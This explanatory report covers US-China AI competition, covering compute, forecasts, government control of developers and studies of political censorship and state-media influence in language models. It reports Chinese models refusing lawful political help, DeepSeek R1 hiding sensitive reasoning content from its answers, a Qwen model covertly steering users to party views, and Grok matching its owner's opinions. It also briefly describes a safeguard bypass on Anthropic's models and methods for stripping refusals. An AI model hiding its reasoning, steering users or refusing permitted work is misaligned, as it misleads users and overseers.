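Even in software, heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee more finished work. Coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code, according to a study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Ding's history would lead us to expect this kind of delay.

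People have started using AI quickly, but organisations are changing more slowly, so Cotra and Ding could both be right. AI research can speed up while armies and most businesses change slowly, because the research happens in a few companies that adopt their own tools faster than anyone else. The leading country might then have far better models for years before it became much more powerful as a result, and its rivals could use that time to catch up.

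Cyberattacks may be an exception, because a small team with a good model could carry them out without reorganising an army. Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He notes that the search for flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly secure.

### Why the dates matter

The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to come soon. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

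Their methods give dates for the first milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extrapolate recent data from Anthropic. METR's report was also the biggest reason for the new forecast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The group greatly underestimated the speedup then, and progress could now turn out to be slower than it forecasts.

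Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, while the company's 2026 paper looks to 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. But he wrote this in May 2026, before METR's report. A forecast that is a year or two too early can also be much more accurate than one that puts such AI decades away.

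If the decisive advances in AI come before 2030, the United States will have most of the chips when they do. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, the United States has seven to 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use.

The later AI research takes off, the more time China has to build its own supply of chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays weak, and in the late 2030s if the United States also restricts key equipment and components. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI research took off only in the 2030s.

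The AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if export controls are weakly enforced. That may be too pessimistic, since even in Rhodium's scenario with looser controls and fast Chinese chip production, the United States has three times as much compute as China that year.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, as Ding thinks it might, the case for export controls looks weaker. The United States would have held China back during years that mattered little, and may have pushed it to build a chip industry and supply chains that later controls couldn't restrict.

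## What each government wants from AI and how it steers developers

The companies that build AI in the United States and China have their own aims. If American developers lead, their models will serve the US government's priorities only as far as the government can steer those companies, and the same is true in China. The Chinese government decides whether a model may reach the Chinese public. The US government has mostly relied on its power as a customer, but in June 2026 it used export law to force two models off the market.

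### What the two governments say they want

Both governments published their main plans in the summer of 2025. The American AI Action Plan, released in July as "Winning the Race", describes a contest for "global dominance". The plan is to win through lighter regulation, more data centres and chip factories, and exports to allies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the goal of "global AI dominance".

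China's State Council launched its AI Plus initiative in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption, with smart devices, AI agents and similar products meant to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. It gives the United Nations a central role, stresses national sovereignty and promises help for developing countries. In July 2026, Xi Jinping announced measures to help those countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

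Both governments wrote these plans partly to win over other countries, and the plans differ less than their slogans suggest. The American plan also lists businesses' slow adoption of AI as a problem, and AI Plus also calls for better basic models.

### Does Beijing want general intelligence?

Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and government services. In his view, they aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He points to robotics, which is a priority in China's latest five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

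Some evidence goes against this view. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, said in April 2023 that China should "attach importance" to developing it, and the city of Beijing published a support programme a month later. But the Chinese term the Politburo used can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would fit Chan's reading. China's costly drive to make its own chips doesn't settle the question, because it would need those chips for either aim.

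The published targets and budgets fit Chan's view better, and there is little public sign of a national project that pools China's chips to build one very powerful model. If he is right, a lag of several months harms Beijing's plans less than the argument about compute assumes. A chip shortage could still hurt, because using AI across most of the economy takes a lot of inference compute.

### How China controls what models may say

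China's main law on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold core socialist values". The official list of those values has 12 entries, including prosperity, democracy, freedom and patriotism, so an engineer can learn very little from the list alone.

The same article also bars models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or encourages separatism. The ban covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information as well, much of which American companies restrict too.

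A company must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
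| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |

The third check includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political and has to train it to give acceptable answers. The pass marks allow some mistakes, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the first check.

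Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they had put large batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. By the end of that year, 302 services had completed registration. A provider that later finds illegal output must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model and report the problem to the authorities.

The state also influences models earlier, through their training data. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) cites the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a collection of training text meant to be both ideologically sound and useful for Chinese-language models.

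The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says that Beijing has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. That is accurate for public services inside China, but the 2023 measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public. So a Chinese developer could remove its filters for foreign customers without violating them, although whatever it had trained into the model would remain.

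### State money and scarce chips

Chinese authorities also influence companies through shareholdings and subsidies. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers to help companies pay for compute.

Following the state's wishes can also slow a developer down. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips after officials had encouraged it to use them. The officials were promoting independence from American chips, even though this set back another national goal, building a better model.

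The chip shortage probably gives the Chinese government more influence over developers. A Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia needs little help from Beijing. If the American rule of November 2026 cuts off those rentals, the developer will depend more on Chinese chips and on facilities that the state helps to plan. American export controls could therefore leave Chinese companies with weaker models and less independence from their government.

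### What Washington demands as a customer

The United States has no general law on the political content of AI models, but the federal government sets conditions for the ones it buys. Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement has a political target, since the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma.

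The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into contract terms, and leaves DEI out of its definition of neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must supply:

- their rules on acceptable use
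- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency can also ask a developer to disclose the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, or any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The second request could reveal Chinese censorship, and it would also cover changes made for the European Union.

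The memo sets no pass mark. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but the vendor can keep selling the same model to everyone else. The rules don't bind national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the government extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) was adding them to its purchasing policy in May 2026.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further by circulating a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", stopped the system from refusing requests because of a company's own policies, and banned foreign AI. The law firm Jenner & Block reports in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*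 that a June draft dropped the first two demands and softened the ban.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon made a similar demand and didn't drop it. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, but its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before.

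In early March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The decision also restricts defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work. In court, the government's lawyer argued that the main problem was trust, because Anthropic might later announce "new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from a company it didn't trust.

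Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had based its designations of Anthropic on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

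The government could shut Anthropic out of military work, but the company still kept its two exceptions. The contract was worth only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. A company that depended on defence contractors might have given in.

Washington can also turn to another supplier. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. When a country has several leading developers, its government needs only one of them to accept its terms.

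### Export law applied to AI models

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers of the most capable models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, based on secret tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for new models.

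Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The fear was that foreign military intelligence services could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method was narrow and had found only minor, already known flaws, which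 other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the government had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and the order also departed from its longstanding advice that using software over a network wasn't an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that producer states have shown the legal power and political will to decide which countries may use frontier models. The will is clear, but the legal power is less certain, because the government lifted the controls within three weeks and Congress is still considering a bill that would give it explicit authority over remote access.

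The order also affected other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

Think tanks on both the left and the right now describe this as licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this outcome when Trump signed the June order, and the Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. The rules were still secret in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

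RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. So far they have delayed each model by two or three weeks, a short time compared with an American lead of several months. Repeated delays could matter more if Chinese developers kept releasing new models freely.

The June order concerned who could use a model, not the content of its answers. But a government that can delay a release can ask for other things in return for allowing it. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to models' answers, though it gives no example.

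### Whose values do the companies follow?

American developers write their own rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The first version, from 2023, drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from business customers and users, and tells models not to push an agenda of their own.

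No legislature approved these documents, and they aren't presented as a description of what Americans believe. An owner's opinions can also get into a model by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model had been trying to match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions.

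The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is to say what "American values" would require. The department holds that the law sets the limits on what the military does, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Anthropic thinks some lawful uses are still wrong. Both positions have a long history in American politics, and the courts haven't fully settled the matter. An American lead in AI would therefore spread the values of whichever companies were ahead, within limits that the government of the day could change.

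Chinese companies also act independently in some ways. They have bought and rented American chips while Beijing urged self-reliance, and some of them pursue AGI whatever the national plans emphasise. Moonshot is a private company, but *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, counts its Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team".

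Chinese developers have much less freedom on political speech. A Chinese company that wants customers at home has to train its model to meet the state's content rules, whatever its founders think. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue the government and keep its private customers. No Chinese developer is known to have challenged the rules in court.

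## What values American and Chinese models show in tests

Chinese models refuse or evade many questions about Chinese politics that American models answer. On less sensitive subjects, the two countries' models are much more alike. American models also describe the Chinese government more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, probably in part because they have learned from Chinese state media.

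### How researchers measure a model's values

The simplest method is to give a model the same survey questions that pollsters give people and compare its answers with those of real populations. However, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, note that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. People also rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a political statement, so a survey may reveal little about the answers they get in normal use.

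Buyl and colleagues therefore asked models to describe political figures, using prompts that didn't mention opinions. In a separate conversation, the same model then rated how positive its description was. Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance which political issues matter, but they can't tell from a low rating which of a person's views or actions caused it.

Refusals are easy to count, but the refusal rate is an imperfect measure of a model's values. A model that answers every question with propaganda has a refusal rate of zero, and some refusals come from ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted some responses as refusals because the model answered that it didn't know the politician.

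Researchers can also ask one model the same question in several languages. The company and the model stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the language. Such a difference doesn't prove state influence, because people writing in Chinese might describe China more favorably even without it.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They chose subjects that the Chinese government had censored online or that Human Rights Watch had reported on. When they asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

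| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

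The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. A general technical weakness among Chinese developers, such as worse data or less computing power, should have affected those questions as well. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before China's 2023 rules on chatbots took effect. That fits the theory that the rules cause the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules are the cause. Seven of their nine models date from 2023.

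### Same request, different country

A newer experiment shows more precisely what Chinese models refuse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They made versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, and tested them on recent models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. The results in English were:

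| Type of request | Four Chinese models refused | Four American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% | 23% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 29% | 0.3% |
| Help with organising people | 60% | 15% |
| Help with expressing an opinion | 33% | 0.5% |

General caution can't explain the first three rows, because nothing else in the requests changed. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

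The Chinese models often refused to help with organised action, even when it supported the government. They refused 24% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 54% of requests to mobilise people behind one. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors allowed much criticism but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action.

The models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government, although most of the models could tell criticism from mobilisation when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. A developer may prefer to block too much because the authorities can punish it for blocking too little.

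American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They almost never refused requests set outside China but refused nearly a quarter of those set inside it. They may have refused because they treat political organising in China as dangerous for the user, though the experiment didn't test this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's systems also refused or flagged some material on Chinese subjects such as the one-child policy.

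Liu and colleagues found no clear evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for others. But assigning the country labels at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when they left out two American models.

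### When refusals disappear

A falling refusal rate doesn't always mean less censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on subjects that are sensitive in China. One small Qwen3.5 model refused nothing, but its answers got the highest possible score for steering the user towards the Chinese Communist Party's view.

Tests that count refusals in English can similarly miss censorship. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

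DeepSeek's R1 sometimes mentioned sensitive content in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found this by asking the model in Chinese about 646 sensitive topics and comparing its visible reasoning with its answers.

American models also change between versions. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the prompts in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, while GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A test of American or Chinese models can therefore go out of date with the next release.

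### Differences between companies

In late 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models from several regions to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the model's country of origin differ in this comparison, it can't show how much each contributes.

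Attitudes to China accounted for only a small part of the variation. The main dimension, which accounted for 55%, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end. A second dimension, which separated critics of China from supporters of a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11%. When Buyl and colleagues grouped the models by region, those from Arab countries stood out most.

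American companies' models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more than other Chinese models did. Baidu's model was more favourable to economic planning, and it favoured China and Russia over the United States and Europe more than Qwen did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the domestic market, while Alibaba also wanted to do well on international rankings. If so, both the state and a company's customers influence the values of a Chinese model.

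These results are for 2024 versions of the models, and the companies' relative positions may have changed since then. Still, the results make it hard to argue that American developers would spread a single set of American values if they led.

### Tests for Chinese state narratives

A US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

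A ratio of four to one doesn't show how common the narratives were, since rates of 4% and 1% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. The test also covered only Chinese narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. People using the model in Spanish would therefore have seen much less propaganda than people using it in Chinese.

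Other tests found more party framing in English answers. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, asked the later Kimi K2.5 about other countries' foreign policy. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, the model added praise for the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found significant party framing in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin ones on the top ten topics. The rates across all topics may be lower.

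Chinese positions can also appear in answers about Europe. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an Estonian audit in which DeepSeek was asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. It answered vaguely and added that China had always supported peace. In another audit, which had only seven questions, DeepSeek was largely accurate about the war in Ukraine when answering in English and Ukrainian but repeated some Kremlin claims in Russian.

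### Chinese state media in American models

The Chinese government also influences models that it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace how this happens:

1. They searched a large public collection of training text for articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.6% of the Chinese part, contained matching passages. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.
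2. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data had included them.
3. They trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both languages. Human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, found the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as chance would predict.

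The third step is the best evidence that state media have an effect of their own. Waight and colleagues also trained separate copies of Llama 2 on ordinary Chinese web text and on news that the state controlled but hadn't scripted. After training each copy on 64,000 examples, they asked it whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely this experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

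The effect also appears outside China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. Speakers of less common languages may be especially exposed to this effect. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

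One of the paper's co-authors, Solomon Messing, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026. All of them were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, so the country of origin still mattered too. (Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the original paper was accepted, as Waight and colleagues disclose.)

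American and Chinese models share some leanings. Both are more favourable to Beijing when used in Chinese, and both are less likely to help with political organising in China. They may also share a Western slant, because English text dominates the training data of many models. The study of political figures by Buyl and colleagues is consistent with this, since answers in Western languages resembled each other. But it compared models with other models, not with public survey answers, so it can't show that both countries' models give answers closer to the views of Western publics than to those of the Chinese public.

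### Removing the censorship

In early 2025, Perplexity released its retrained version of R1 as R1 1776. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that China censors and built a system to detect questions about them. They used it to collect 40,000 user prompts in several languages and trained the model further on factual answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

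This kind of retraining needs very little compute. If each prompt and answer came to 2,000 tokens, the whole set would contain 80 million. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so the rule given earlier puts one pass through the data at:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training Kimi K2 Thinking took over 200,000 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Repeated passes and failed attempts must have raised Perplexity's total, but even a hundred times more would be a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a new model.

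In *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples to make sure it was "fully 'uncensored'". *R1dacted* (2025), an independent study, found that R1 1776 refused none of 10,030 prompts that the original model had censored, but only about 38–42% of its answers were factually accurate.

Compressing the model could also bring the refusals back. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-parameter version, one at full precision and one compressed to 8 bits per parameter. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests, while the full copy refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service used the compressed copy, so customers got a more heavily censored model than the full-precision one Perplexity had evaluated during development.

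Researchers can also reduce censorship without retraining a model, by adjusting its internal signals while it answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used this method to cut political refusals in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from 92% to 24%. Smaller models kept about a third of their refusals.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is more than a removable surface layer but not permanent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which some of that censorship carried over to models distilled from R1. A company that distils a Chinese model to save money could therefore copy some of its political tendencies unintentionally. Chinese developers who distil Claude or GPT models might likewise copy American ones, though these studies didn't test that.

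### Does more compute change a model's values?

The closest thing to a direct link between compute and expressed values comes from Waight and colleagues, who compared larger and smaller American models. The percentages show how often the answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer in English:

| Company | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
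| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet: 69% | Claude Opus: 88% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 73% | GPT-4o: 84% |

Messing also found that current models complete state media phrases much more often than the older ones. Larger models can memorise more training data, so more compute may lead an American model to absorb more Chinese propaganda. If so, extra chips would reduce the influence that supporters of the compute argument expect them to increase, at least among people who write in Chinese. But two pairs of models are weak evidence, because the models in each pair probably differ in data and training methods as well as size.

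A shortage of memory chips could also affect models' values by giving developers more reason to compress their models. Compression brought back R1 1776's refusals, but this is a single case, and testing the compressed version before release would have caught the problem.

The other evidence in these studies suggests that data, training choices and law shape the values models show. Training on a few thousand state media articles changed Llama 2's answers about China, and training on 40,000 prompts stopped most of R1's refusals. Changing what a model says about politics takes very little compute compared with building a frontier model.

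## Whose models the rest of the world uses

A developer can reach foreign users by running a model for them on its own chips, or by publishing the weights so that others can run it on theirs. Chinese models have spread widely through published weights, and this uses almost none of China's scarce compute. But Chinese companies earn little from it, and the people who run a model decide much of what it does.

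### How many chips it takes to serve foreign users

For every token it reads or writes, a model performs about two operations per active parameter. In the week to 22 November 2026, six popular Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can use models from many companies, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). If each model had 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek's R1 does, the work came to:

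2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.11 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 55,000 H100s could do this in a week at a quarter of their peak speed. That is only 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. (The real number could be lower, because hosts save results for text a model has already read, or higher, because long texts take extra work.)

Serving most of the world's businesses would take far more. The American investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that open models handled about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month in September 2026, as 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports. That was 19% of business use, so total business use would be about 15 quadrillion tokens a month. Running all of it on models the size of R1 would take about 1.7 million H100s, or 60% of China's compute, not counting what China would need to serve users at home.

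Open weights avoid this limit. The American company Cursor built its coding tool on a Chinese open model. Another American company, Fireworks, supplied the infrastructure to run it, so neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government had to provide chips.

### Did the shortage make Chinese developers publish their models?

A company that can't serve foreign customers loses little by letting others serve them. It may also gain a reputation and benefit from outside engineers' improvements. If this reasoning is right, American export controls may have helped spread Chinese models.

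*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting how often developers copied projects in the weeks around four American policy decisions. Three of these tightened export controls, and the fourth, the CHIPS Act of August 2022, subsidised American chip production. To rule out a general rise in Chinese activity, the paper compares language-model projects with other projects.

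Around the time of these decisions, developers classed as Chinese increased their copying of language-model projects by 0.143 copies per project per week, and those classed as American increased theirs by 0.012. The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks.

Jin and colleagues used a crude method to guess each developer's country from the time of day. They counted activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so unless the researchers converted the times, their Chinese group includes activity from the European working day and the New York morning.

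Other events could also explain part of the rise. The last of the four decisions came on 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released its V3 model later that month. Chinese developers may have been responding to DeepSeek rather than to the US decisions.

Even a perfect count of copies would only measure how developers use open projects and wouldn't explain why companies publish their models. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association. They also found that, relative to American researchers, Chinese researchers published more papers on saving compute after the October 2022 controls. But they compared numbers of papers rather than shares, so general growth in Chinese AI research could produce the same pattern.

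The policy history suggests that the chip shortage strengthened an existing preference for open source. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that China's 2017 AI plan already promoted open-source platforms. The Chinese state's support for open software dates to the early 2000s, when it backed a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Windows. Luong leaves open whether China's approach to AI reflects preference or necessity.

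The number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of open American models grew from 213 to 622. The Chinese growth came after the export controls, but also after the release of ChatGPT, which led companies everywhere to build language models.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models even though it owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. Companies that are behind have reasons to publish whether or not they are short of compute, since free models attract users who would otherwise choose the leader's product. The shortage could still matter indirectly, by keeping Chinese companies behind.

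If this is why Chinese developers publish their models, they may stop as the models improve. Alibaba kept private the weights of Qwen3-Max, which Luong lists as the Chinese model with the most training compute in 2025. But Moonshot has continued to publish its best models, including Kimi K3. If more Chinese developers followed Alibaba, foreign companies could no longer run the best Chinese models themselves, and China's reach would again depend on its own chips.

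### Downloads, tokens and money

Depending on the measure, Chinese developers have most of the world's users or hardly any:

| What researchers count | Date | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open models | Total to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models built on open ones | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | November 2026 | about two-thirds |
| US companies' spending on models | September 2026 | about 4% |
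| Visits to leading American and Chinese chatbot sites | August 2025 | 7% |
| Scientific papers with no Chinese link that use one model family | January to June 2026 | 9% |

The first two rows come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Both rows leave out closed models, which nobody outside the company can download, and these include most of the leading American products.

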